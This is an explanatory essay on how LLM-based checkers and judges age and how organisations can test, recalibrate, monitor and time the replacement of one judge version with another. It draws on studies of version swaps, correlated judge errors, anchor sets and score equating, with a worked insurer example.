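A checker becomes outdated more slowly when something outside it determines the correct verdict. *Odds Law* (2026) gives proof checkers and type systems as examples. A type system is a set of rules that a computer uses to reject certain programs, such as one that tries to add a name to a number. The rules limit false acceptances no matter who or what wrote the program. A judge with a verified reference answer is in nearly the same position, since it can grade a stronger model without being able to solve the problem itself.

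A checker that sorts work into fixed categories probably stays useful longer than one that judges quality. In the contact-centre study, model size mattered less for classification than for judging. On judging, decision models with 9 billion parameters achieved less than half the agreement of versions with 27 billion. A filter that only has to recognise billing complaints may last for years if the kinds of complaints customers make stay the same.

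A checker probably becomes outdated fastest when it has to work out the answer itself and the system it checks has become better at doing so. Training that system against the checker makes this worse, as do new kinds of question. Code review looks especially exposed, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much better at writing correct programs than at recognising them. The insurer's checker should remain reliable when comparing sums with the claim file, but its reading of disputed clauses may already be out of date.

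None of these experiments followed one checker through several years of real use. To measure how a checker ages, an organisation would have to keep it fixed and regularly take a random sample of the items it has checked, including those it passed. The organisation would record which system produced each item, and people would mark the sample without seeing the checker's verdicts. A current model would also judge the same sample. If both models lost accuracy, the work would probably have become harder, and if only the old one did, it would have fallen behind. The current model could not take over most of the human marking, because a judge no more accurate than the system it evaluates can at best halve the number of human marks needed.

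A small decline in the checker's accuracy is much harder to detect than a collapse. In the insurer's example, a random sample of 200 accepted letters would contain about two bad ones if the checker still caught 90 per cent of errors, and about 11 if it missed half. But to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in missed errors from 10 to 13.6 per cent, the insurer would need roughly 1,250 bad letters from each period. If one draft in ten is bad, people would have to read about 12,500 drafts per period to find that many. At ten minutes per draft, that would take more than 2,000 hours.

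Texas is better placed to collect such data, because human scorers already mark a random sample of its exam answers. The state's supplier regularly rebuilds the scoring engine, so the existing records cover an updated checker rather than an old one. But if the supplier has kept last year's engine, it could run both versions on this year's sample and measure the value of the update.

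## What changes when one checker is swapped for another

A newer judge can be more accurate on average and still do harm when it replaces an older one. It may reject work that the older judge rightly passed, or score everything higher or lower, so that different work passes the old threshold. To isolate the effect of the swap, Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of each judge the same 348 research proposals in machine learning. They tested three pairs of adjacent versions: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. Anyone can download these models, so no provider could alter them during the study.

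### Three kinds of failure

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score with a short formula:

s = g(w · z + b)

Here z is the list of the judge's assessments of a proposal on criteria such as soundness, evidence and novelty, and w is the weight it gives to each criterion. The constant b is added to every proposal's total, and g turns the total into the final score. A new version can differ from the old one in b, w or g. The table shows how such changes affect five invented proposals when the pass mark is 6.

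| Proposal | Old judge | Scale shifts (b) | Order changes (w) | Judge stops telling cases apart (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

A change in b shifts every score by the same amount. In the table, every score rises by one point, so proposal D now passes. Raising the pass mark to 7 would restore the old decisions.

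A change in w can reverse the order of two proposals. Suppose the judge rates only soundness and novelty, giving C 7 for soundness and 3 for novelty, and D 4 and 8. The old judge gives soundness three quarters of the weight, so C scores 6 and D scores 5. The new one gives novelty three quarters, so C scores 4 and D scores 7. The average of all five scores is still 6 and three proposals still pass, so an organisation that watches only those two figures would miss the change. No new pass mark can restore the old decisions. A table for converting old scores into new ones would not work either, because two proposals with the same old score can get different new ones.

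If g becomes almost flat, nearly every proposal gets the same score. Any pass mark then admits all five proposals or none, and anyone who wants the best two has to pick at random.

Real upgrades can mix these changes. The scores show which kind dominates, but not which criteria gained or lost weight.

### What happened in the three upgrades

Zhang and Yang measured shifts in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. They also took the top 30 per cent of proposals under each version, as a funder might, and counted how much of that selection changed. The last row of the table gives the gap between the average scores of 12 sound and 12 flawed proposals, so the higher the figure, the better the judge separates them.

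| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in average score | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Change in the top 30 per cent | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Distance between sound and flawed | 1.88 to 3.17 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.73 to 0.24 |

Qwen's scale mainly shifted upward. If its scores follow a bell curve, a proposal that used to score in the middle of the range would now get a higher score than about 63 per cent of the old ones.

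The new version of Gemma mainly changed the order of the proposals. It was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old version on the third that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the average score hardly moved, and the small shift could be chance.

The new version of Mistral gave 93 per cent of proposals the same score, so it no longer distinguished between them. Two random selections of 30 per cent of the proposals would differ in 70 per cent of their members, so a change of 59 per cent is close to what chance would produce.

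The new Mistral still responded to the content of the proposals. It wrote specific reasons for each one, and when asked only to list defects, it separated sound from flawed proposals better than the old version did. It failed when turning that assessment into a score. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning restored part of the spread in scores. When the same two versions reviewed computer code, the new one was much more lenient but used a normal range of scores. Qwen showed no clear shift on code. A swap that ruins one organisation's checker may therefore be harmless for another that uses the same model for a different task.

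Changing to another company's model was usually more disruptive. Across twelve such pairings, 40 to 77 per cent of the top selection changed, and averages moved by up to 1.6 standard deviations.

### How much a judge disagrees with itself

A judge can score the same proposal differently the second time, so some of the selection would have changed even without an upgrade. Zhang and Yang measured this by having every version score the proposals a second time.

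| Change in the top 30 per cent | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, scored twice | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| New version, scored twice | 29% | 11% | 3% |
| Excess from changing version | 12 points | 35 points | 14 points |

The excess is the change between versions minus the average of the two reruns. It implies changes between versions of about 38, 52 and 34 per cent in this comparison. These differ from the first set of figures, probably in part because many proposals tie and the choice between them is arbitrary. On these numbers, the upgrade accounts for about a third of Qwen's turnover and two thirds of Gemma's, and the rest would have happened without it.

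Mistral's 14 points mean less. The new version picked almost the same proposals twice only because the software broke its many ties the same way each time. The old version's selection changed by 38 per cent when it was rerun, more than the two versions' selections differed in this comparison, so it was already a poor tool for choosing the top 30 per cent. The stronger evidence that this upgrade did damage is that the new version gave 93 per cent of proposals the same score.

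Switching to a newer version of a leading commercial model changed the ranking less but made the scoring a good deal stricter. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, 27 per cent of the top selection changed, compared with 18 per cent when GPT-5.5 scored the proposals twice. But scores fell by 0.73 standard deviations, and a third of the proposals moved to the other side of a pass mark of 6. An organisation that picks the best proposals would hardly have noticed the swap, while one with a fixed pass mark would have applied a much harsher standard.

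Repeated scoring can also reveal an unannounced swap. *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias in compressed language models, describes a Gemini judge that changed its labels from one day to the next, although the researchers had changed nothing. When their other judge, Claude, scored 150 answers a second time, it agreed with its earlier decisions in 95.3 per cent of cases. The researchers made Claude the main judge and pinned Gemini to one version for all later scoring.

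### Giving both versions the same facts

One innocent explanation for the different scores is that the newer model's training data covers more, perhaps including a method missing from the older model's data. If so, giving both versions the same information should bring their scores together.

Zhang and Yang tried this with short packets of facts drawn from each proposal. They also prepared placebo packets of true statements about the research area that didn't help in assessing the proposal.

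| Distance between old and new scores | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| No packet | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Relevant facts | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Placebo facts | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The irrelevant facts narrowed the gap at least as much as the relevant ones, so the packets' small effect seems to come from adding text rather than from its content. A list of each proposal's weaknesses appeared to help more with Qwen, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with Mistral.

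This makes a difference in basic knowledge an unlikely explanation but does not rule out other differences in information. The fact packets touched on only about 5 per cent of the weaknesses that human reviewers found, and even the lists of weaknesses covered only 29 per cent. Evidence chosen by an expert might have brought the scores closer together.

The judges' written reasons suggest that the old and new versions also assess proposals differently. Another model compared the two versions' reasons for every proposal whose score had changed by at least a point. The versions made the same assessment but scored it differently in only 46 per cent of the Qwen cases, 19 per cent of the Gemma cases and 16 per cent of the Mistral cases. In most of the others, they had found different defects. The new Qwen listed more defects than the old one but still reached more favourable conclusions. No person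 checked this comparison, so the percentages are rough.

The insurer therefore could not reproduce the 2024 model's verdicts just by sending a new model the same claim file and instructions.

### Larger and newer judges

Organisations usually accept this disruption because they expect the new judge to be better. Yang and colleagues tested that expectation on two upgrade paths: four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2, a Chinese model. They compared each judge with the next one in its path on three sets of paired answers with human verdicts, which made 18 comparisons.

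Only two of the 18 showed a reliable gain, and both came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 with the next size up. On LLMBar, a test built to mislead judges, that change raised accuracy from 46.3 to 61.7 per cent. The largest Qwen3, with eight times as many parameters as the second smallest, reached 67.8 per cent. On another test, PandaLM, the largest was slightly less accurate than the smallest. No MiniMax release differed from the one before it by more than 2.2 percentage points.

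These results are a reason not to replace a checker at every release on the assumption that the next version must be better, but they do not show that upgrades are useless. The MiniMax releases were closely related, and several small improvements can add up even if each is too small to detect. The improvement on JudgeBench from GPT-4o to the best judges of 2026 was far larger.

Stronger judges were less biased, but they still showed some bias. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order of two answers, the smallest Qwen3 changed its verdict 32 per cent of the time and the MiniMax judges 12 to 15 per cent. Adding harmless padding to an answer misled the smallest Qwen3 in 55 per cent of cases and the MiniMax judges in about 13 per cent. The newest of the four MiniMax releases was the most affected by order, changing 14.7 per cent of its verdicts. An organisation that shows its judge both orders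 as a precaution should therefore keep doing so after an upgrade.

### Why several judges may count as two

A panel of judges may make any one swap less important, but how many bad letters it stops depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each pass 10 per cent of bad letters and the majority decides. If their mistakes are unrelated, the panel passes only 2.8 per cent. If they all miss the same letters, it still passes 10 per cent, and the insurer pays three times as much without stopping any more bad letters.

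Researchers measure where a panel falls between these extremes by the correlation between its members' errors, which is 0 for unrelated mistakes and 1 for identical ones. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries as much independent information as this many separate judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. The correlation between the judges was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that figure above about 2.6. On one set of questions, the panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. On two other sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about one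 time in eleven.

Asking the same model several times helps even less. Yang and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by a Qwen3 judge, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. One vote from the smallest Qwen3 was right 46.3 per cent of the time, three votes 47.5 per cent and five votes 48.2 per cent. This is a weak example, since a judge that is usually wrong has little to gain from a majority vote. Their comparison across all such panels on the same test is more convincing. Predictions that assumed independent errors typically missed the real accuracy by 7.8 points, while predictions that allowed for the correlation missed by 0.8.

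Better judges may share more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three judges from different companies: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right on 91 to 93 per cent of the pairs in one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Using different companies helped little, because leading judges from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with one another. By contrast, ten judges made from five weaker open models, each run with two sets of instructions, provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges.

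Leading models and small open ones had an average error correlation of only 0.07, which gives some support to keeping an old checker as a second reader. But weak judges also add their own mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues combined five small models with six leading ones, the mixed panel was right on 91.5 per cent of the pairs, while the GPT, Claude and Grok trio was right on 93.3 per cent. On a second test, of answer safety, the mixed panel did better, scoring 71.3 per cent against 68.0. An organisation would have to try both panels on its own cases to know which it needed.

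A panel can be useful even when its count of effective judges is low. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, used 21 combinations of model and instructions that were worth about 2.6 independent judges, yet the panel was more accurate than any single combination. The formula describes how much independent information the votes contain and does not predict how accurate the majority will be.

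A panel can also limit sudden changes in a standard during an upgrade. If one of three judges changes, the majority verdict can change only where the other two disagree, which happens less often the more similar their errors are. Correlated judges are therefore better at preventing sudden changes in a standard than at preventing errors in it.

### Which changed verdicts do harm

So far these figures mostly count changes, and a changed verdict is harmful only if the old one was right. Suppose the insurer's 2024 model makes 95 mistakes on 1,000 letters, as in the earlier example, and a new model makes 60. The two disagree on 105 letters. Since a letter can only pass or fail, every disagreement is either a mistake repaired or a mistake added:

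repaired + added = 105

repaired − added = 95 − 60 = 35

The new model therefore corrects 70 of the old model's mistakes but gives the wrong verdict on 35 letters that the old model judged correctly. Two thirds of the changes are improvements. If the new model had made 90 mistakes and the two models had still disagreed on 105 letters, it would have corrected 55 mistakes and added 50.

AI researchers call a mistake that the new model makes but the old one didn't a negative flip, a term that *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) used for models that classify images. *MUSCLE* (2024) compared versions of language models on ordinary tasks and found more negative flips when the gain from an update was smaller. Frequent minor upgrades may therefore not be worthwhile for an organisation that pays a fixed cost each time it changes its checker.

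Sending doubtful cases back to the old model can fix some of the new model's mistakes, but it can also discard correct answers. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs of negative flips in questions about general knowledge, mathematics and programming. No single sign worked across tasks and updates. They then returned the riskiest 10 per cent of questions to the old model. This raised accuracy by 1.8 points in one programming test, but in other cases the loss of correct new answers largely cancelled out the gain from fixing mistakes. They studied models that answer questions, not judges, but the same trade-off applies to any checker with a fallback.

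### What evidence about true quality adds

Human marks can show whether a swap repaired a checker or damaged it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models mark 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and compared five changes of version. Two of them moved scores by similar amounts in opposite directions:

| | Shift in average score | Average distance from human marks | Agreement with human marks |
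|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 133 lower | 56 below, then 189 below | 0.36, then 0.25 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 125 higher | 148 below, then 23 below | 0.18, then 0.33 |

The agreement figures are a form of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Agreement with the human marks fell after the first swap and rose substantially after the second, but a school that saw only the shift in scores would have judged the two swaps about equally disruptive.

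The Sonnet upgrade did harm mainly by shifting the scale of the scores. The new model's scores followed the order of the human marks about as well as the old model's, with a correlation of 0.53 instead of 0.51. A school could therefore remove most of the average error by adjusting the scores, but scores for particular essays would still differ from the human marks. Without an adjustment, the school would report a 133-point decline in its pupils' writing when the writing had not changed.

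The Nova upgrade shows the downside of keeping a checker for consistency. With a pass mark of 600, the old version failed 56 per cent of all the essays even though humans had given them high enough marks to pass. Keeping it would have preserved a stable standard that was wrong for more than half the pupils. The human marks have limits too, since they came from essay-correction websites and each essay had only one set.

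The same reasoning changes how to interpret Zhang and Yang's upgrades. The Gemma upgrade reordered the most proposals beyond the usual variation, but the new Gemma's scores also tracked human reviewers' opinions of soundness more closely than those of any of the other five judges, with a correlation of 0.59 against 0.29 to 0.35. It became stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, as a better judge should, so much of the reordering probably corrected the old version's mistakes. The new Qwen separated the 24 test proposals better than the old one, and its extra leniency partly corrected the old version's tendency to score sound work too low. The new Mistral was clearly worse at scoring proposals.

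These conclusions depend on how reliable the reviewers' opinions are. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took its proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The reviewers had read the finished papers, including the results, while the models saw only the plans, so a reviewer may have marked down a sound plan because its results were disappointing. To check for this, Ho and colleagues asked twelve researchers to assess 327 of the plans without the results. The overall pattern of the models' errors was much the same whether their verdicts were compared with the reviewers' or the researchers', with about 65 per cent of unsound plans approved on average. This makes the reviewers' scores more credible as a rough guide, but they could still be wrong about any particular proposal.

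A conclusive study would need that verdict for every case whose outcome changed, along with repeated scores from both versions to remove random variation. It could then report how many mistakes each swap repaired, how many it added and what kind they were. Two swaps with the same totals can do different amounts of harm, depending on the kinds of mistakes involved. If most of the 35 mistakes added in the insurer's example were false acceptances, more wrong letters might reach customers even though the new checker was more accurate than the old one.

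## How to time and carry out a replacement

When an organisation installs a checker, it can plan when to consider a replacement, how to test it and how to switch back if the new checker turns out worse. That way, it does not have to keep the same checker for ever or change it at every release.

### How long to keep a checker

Engineers also have to decide when to replace machines that cost more to run as they age. Roll and Sachish (1978) set out the classical method in *Combined Overhaul and Replacement Policies for Deteriorating Equipment*. For each possible interval between replacements, engineers add the price of a replacement to the running costs over that interval, then divide by its length in years. They choose the interval with the lowest average yearly cost.

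For a checker, suppose each swap costs K, and count only the harm that an up-to-date checker would have prevented. If that harm starts at zero and grows by c each year, it reaches cT a year after T years and averages cT/2:

Average yearly cost = K/T + cT/2

The first part falls as T grows and the second part rises. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, at T = √(2K/c).

With invented figures of $200,000 for K and $100,000 per year for c, the best interval is two years:

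| Years between swaps | Swaps, per year | Harm, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| 2 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 3 | $66,667 | $150,000 | $216,667 |
| 4 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |

The estimate of c can be rough. An organisation that gets it wrong by a factor of two will pay only about 6 per cent more than the minimum.

If c rises fourfold, the best interval falls to one year and the yearly cost doubles to $400,000. If K falls fourfold instead, the best interval is also one year, but the yearly cost halves to $100,000. Anything that makes a swap cheaper, such as a ready set of test cases, therefore saves money and lets the organisation change its checker more often.

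The answer also depends on whose harm the organisation counts. In the earlier example, the insurer would have received only a fifth of the savings from a better checker. An organisation that counted only a fifth of the harm here would wait about four and a half years instead of two.

### Where the formula fails

The formula is only an illustration, and it works worst for rare disasters. Suppose an approver's chance of letting through a command that does $1 billion of damage starts at zero and rises by one in 1,000 per year. Then c is $1 million, and the formula gives a replacement interval of about seven and a half months. But after two years the chance that the disaster has happened is only about one in 500, so an organisation that estimated c from its own records would almost certainly put it at zero and never replace the approver. An average over many replacements is also little use to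 a company that one such loss would bankrupt.

The formula also assumes that harm grows steadily and that each new checker starts afresh. But harm may jump on the day a new drafting system arrives. A new checker may also be worse than the old one, as the new Mistral model was at scoring proposals. The provider may also shut the old model down before the best date to replace it.

Measuring c also takes work. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) calls the harm "staleness cost" and defines it by the old model's expected loss on current queries. To measure that loss, the insurer would need people to mark current letters.

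### Cases with known answers

The easiest way to prepare for a replacement is to build an anchor set, a fixed set of cases of known quality that both the old and the new checker score. Zhang and Yang used 48 research proposals: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary submissions. The insurer could combine real letters with letters containing planted mistakes. Marking 48 letters at ten minutes each would take its handlers eight hours in total.

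The mix of cases matters as much as the number. When Zhang and Yang drew only eight anchors at random, they could not use 62 per cent of the draws to test whether a judge could separate sound proposals from flawed ones. When they kept the mix fixed, 16 to 24 anchors gave the same diagnosis as the full set at least 94 per cent of the time for the Qwen and Gemma upgrades.

Very easy cases reveal little. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in rankings that compare every model with a single baseline model, also called an anchor. The researchers tried 22 baselines on 750 prompts and compared each ranking with one based on all pairs of models. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

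With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using a middling model as the baseline gave a tau of 0.96, while using the strongest model, o3, gave 0.82. On about 500 of the prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts did not show which of the others was better. The choice of baseline affected the rankings about as much as the choice of judge.

Marked letters differ from baseline models, but a letter that any checker would pass is uninformative for the same reason. The insurer should include borderline letters and add harder ones as its drafting systems improve. If it replaces only a quarter of the set at a time, it can still use the remaining letters to compare new results with old ones.

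### Telling a changed judge from changed work

Anchors are also useful between swaps. If the insurer's pass rate suddenly falls, the letters may have got worse, or the provider may have changed the model behind an alias. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes that the current judge rescore one anchor at regular intervals while a monitor tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human marks. New letters cannot affect that gap, so a shift means the judge has changed.

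Li's alarm works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each rescored anchor that the judge has become stricter. If the judge has not changed, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 40, the level that triggers the alarm, is at most one in 40. In a second series, the monitor bets that the judge has become more lenient. Across both series, the risk of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts.

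The usual method repeats a statistical test at the 5 per cent level after every new score, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm. In Li's experiments, it reported a change in 75 per cent of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's own method detected a silent switch between two Gemini models in all 60 runs. When the judge received stricter instructions instead, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge rather than the work in 110 of 120 runs.

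This alarm cannot detect ageing, because a pinned 2024 model will keep scoring the same anchors in much the same way while it misses more and more of the mistakes in new letters.

### A test of about 200 calls

When a possible successor appears, both versions score the anchors several times. Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls, which would cost the insurer about $4 at 2 cents a verdict. The test asks three questions in a fixed order, and the first warning sign determines the action:

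| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge still tell cases apart? | More than half its scores are identical, or sound and flawed cases are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Withhold it |
| Has it changed the order of cases? | The versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself | Rescore the cases with the new judge, or keep the old judge |
| Has only its scale moved? | More than 10 per cent of cases cross the pass mark | Recalibrate |

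Zhang and Yang tried the test on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The new version still separated sound anchors from flawed ones, but 12.5 per cent of the anchors crossed the pass mark, so they recalibrated. Among 220 other proposals, 32.7 per cent got a different decision before recalibration and 19.1 per cent still did afterwards. The anchor results had led to a useful remedy but understated how many decisions would change.

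For this pair, Zhang and Yang applied only the first and third questions. Kendall's tau on the anchors was 0.85 between the two versions, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 between repeated runs of each version. Applying the second question strictly would have meant rescoring instead.

They describe their thresholds as a proposal, formalised after they had seen some of the results. The limit of 0.30 is also unreliable for borderline cases. When they resampled the anchors, it flagged the failed Mistral upgrade only 51 per cent of the time. The share of identical scores gave a much clearer warning. An organisation should check both figures, and run a larger test if either is close to its limit.

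### Converting old scores into new ones

Educational testers have long recalibrated scores. Kolen (1988) explains that a student who happens to take an easier version of a test would have an unfair advantage if nobody adjusted the scores. Testers call this adjustment equating. The linear form treats two scores as equivalent if they lie the same number of standard deviations from their averages. Pearson's *Formula for Equating* uses it to find the pass mark for a new test:

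x = x̄ + (sₓ/sᵧ)(y − ȳ)

Here y is a score on the old scale and x is its equivalent on the new one. The averages are ȳ and x̄, and the standard deviations are sᵧ and sₓ.

In the earlier example, the 2024 model gave the June letters an average of 84 and the newer model gave the same letters 91. Suppose the standard deviations were 10 for the 2024 model and 5 for the newer one. The old threshold of 80 then becomes 91 + (5/10)(80 − 84) = 89. Adding only the seven-point difference in averages would give 87, which is too lenient by the old standard.

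*Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating* (Dorans, Moses and Eignor, 2010) warns that an error in the conversion can affect every examinee's score. At the insurer, a badly chosen anchor set could shift the threshold for every letter.

Linear equating converts scores along a rising straight line, so whichever of two cases scored higher before the conversion still scores higher afterwards. It therefore cannot restore the old decisions on cases whose order has changed, like proposals C and D in the earlier example.

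When Zhang and Yang fitted such a line to at least 40 randomly chosen proposals, it typically removed about four fifths of the average gap between the two Qwen versions. But even a line fitted to all the proposals removed less than 8 per cent of the variation in the gap from one proposal to another.

For Gemma, a line fitted to 24 anchors increased the average gap from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations. The old Gemma had given every anchor a score between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to show how its scale related to the new model's. The insurer's anchors should therefore include some very bad letters as well as borderline ones.

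Equating can also preserve a bad standard. The old Amazon Nova model marked Brazilian essays far too harshly, and converting its pass mark to the new model's scale would have kept that harshness. An organisation with recent human marks should use them to set the new threshold directly.

### Running both checkers in parallel

An anchor set is too small to cover every case that comes up in real use. The insurer can therefore send each letter to both models for a limited period. The 2024 model's verdict still decides the outcome, and the software only records the new model's verdict. At 2 cents each, 10,000 extra verdicts a month cost $200.

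Examining the disagreements takes longer. In the earlier example, the two models disagreed on 105 letters in every 1,000, or 1,050 a month, and a handler would need 175 hours to read them all. A random sample of 200 would take about 33 hours. If the new model is right about two thirds of the sample, it is probably right about between 60 and 73 per cent of all the disagreements, which is enough to show that it makes fewer mistakes overall than the old one. The handler should not know which model gave which verdict, and should also read some letters that both models passed, because the models may make the same mistakes.

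The insurer should write down its decision rule before it sees these results, much as manufacturers do when the FDA approves their updates in advance. The rule might require the new model to correct more mistakes than it adds and to pass no more bad letters than the old one.

If the new model passes, the insurer can switch one kind of letter at a time. It has to start early, because it can return to the old model only while the provider still serves it. With 92 days' notice, as customers had for GPT-4o, an insurer with a ready anchor set could spend a week on the test and a month running both models. That would leave almost eight weeks to switch gradually while the old model was still available. An insurer that still had to collect and mark its anchors would have less time.

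The main danger is that the parallel period becomes permanent. While both models run, nobody has to decide, and each month's disagreements give a reason for another month of study. In the US mortgage market, the old credit score and its first approved rival are due to stay in use together for more than two years, although both scores count there. If both verdicts count at the insurer, staff may also start to choose the more convenient one. The insurer can reduce these risks by setting an end date at the start and a rule for what happens if nobody decides. For example, the new model could take over automatically if it has met the written conditions.

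### Retraining the same checker

An organisation that can train its own checker may prefer to update it regularly. Singh and colleagues trained three judges on older models' answers, then trained them further on newer models' answers. All three became better at assessing the newer answers, and two did nearly as well as judges trained from scratch on those answers.

On older answers, two of the updated judges did better than judges trained only on newer answers, and one did worse. The experiment covered only mathematics problems and one training method, so it does not show that updating works for every kind of checker.

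Roll and Sachish's work on machines suggests how updates could fit into a longer plan. In their example, a machine costs 70,000 to replace, and its running costs start at 4,000 a year and rise by 8,000 each year. Without overhauls, the best time to replace it is after about 4.2 years. Three overhauls at 5,000 each extend this to 5.8 years and cut the average yearly cost from about 37,500 to 33,200. An overhaul delays the larger expense without making the machine new, and retraining may do the same for a checker.

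The main objection is that a retrained checker is a new checker and needs the same tests as a replacement. A series of small changes can also move the standard a long way without anyone deciding to do so. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) also reports that methods which retrain whenever the data shift do so far too often when retraining is expensive. The method it proposes forecasts how well the old and new models would perform and accounts for the forecast's uncertainty. This method beat existing ones on seven datasets, all for classification tasks rather than LLM judges.

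They also proved a limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile over N periods:

Number of retrainings ≤ N − √(α/L)

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every case in one period wrong. L is the largest possible difference in error rate between models trained one period apart. Suppose retraining and retesting cost the insurer $200,000, and a wrong verdict costs $20. With 10,000 letters a month, α is 1. If a month of newer data changes the error rate by at most one percentage point, L is 0.01 and the square root is 10. The insurer should then retrain at most twice in a year, and not at all if it plans to use the checker for only ten months. The best number may be lower. Regol and colleagues note that the cost ratio behind α is hard to specify.

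### Expiry dates

An organisation can instead set an expiry date when it first approves a checker for use. It can base the date on the replacement formula, which gives two years with the figures above. A provider's shutdown date already has a similar effect on rented models, but an organisation that sets its own can choose a date that suits its work and prepare for it from the first day.

There is little direct evidence on expiry dates for AI checkers, and the obvious objection is that a checker's age doesn't measure its quality. Most of the upgrades that Yang and colleagues compared brought no reliable gain, so a strict date could force an organisation to pay for a replacement that improves nothing.

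It is better to set an expiry date for the checker's approval than for the checker itself. On that date, managers must either renew the approval on the basis of fresh tests or start a replacement. For the insurer, the anchor test and a month of parallel running would take about 41 hours of handlers' time, or roughly $2,000 at $50 an hour, plus a few hundred dollars for the models. The total is about 1 per cent of the $200,000 cost of replacing the checker.

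Managers can still renew the approval every time without looking closely. Someone who did not install the checker should therefore review the tests, as banks have long required for their own models. The insurer also needs a fallback in case nobody renews the approval in time. Sending every letter to the handlers would be safe but might overwhelm them, so the insurer could start by sending only the kinds of letter in which mistakes do most harm.

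### A second check

Adding a newer model alongside the old one avoids a full replacement. If the newer model only monitors the old one and cannot veto letters, it blocks no additional good letters and does not have to read every letter.

Li tested having a cheap judge score every item and a stronger judge score a sample. The cheap judge cost one eighth as much per item, so using the stronger judge on a tenth of the items brought the total to 22.5 per cent of the cost of using it on everything. In Li's tests, such arrangements detected a decline in quality at 21 to 43 per cent of the full cost.

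This worked only when Li monitored each topic separately. Using a single average over all topics, Li never detected a mild decline in just one, even when the stronger judge read 30 per cent of the items. The insurer should track storm damage, burst pipes and foreign-currency claims separately, because a serious problem with one kind of letter may hardly change the overall average.

The main objection is that the stronger judge may also be wrong. It can share the first judge's mistakes, and its provider can change it, so Li added human-marked anchors.

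### Human review of samples

The insurer needs human marks on current letters to estimate c, refresh its anchors and find mistakes that every model shares. If handlers read 200 randomly chosen letters a month, including some that the checker passed, they would spend 400 hours a year on them. At $50 an hour, this comes to $20,000 a year, a tenth of the cost of one swap in the illustration.

People also make mistakes and disagree about borderline letters, so two handlers should mark part of the sample independently.

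A sample of this size misses small declines in accuracy and is also very unlikely to include a rare catastrophic error. If one letter in 100,000 contains such an error, handlers who check 2,400 letters a year have only about a 2 per cent chance of seeing one in that year. Planted mistakes are a better test for such errors, because the insurer can create as many as it needs.
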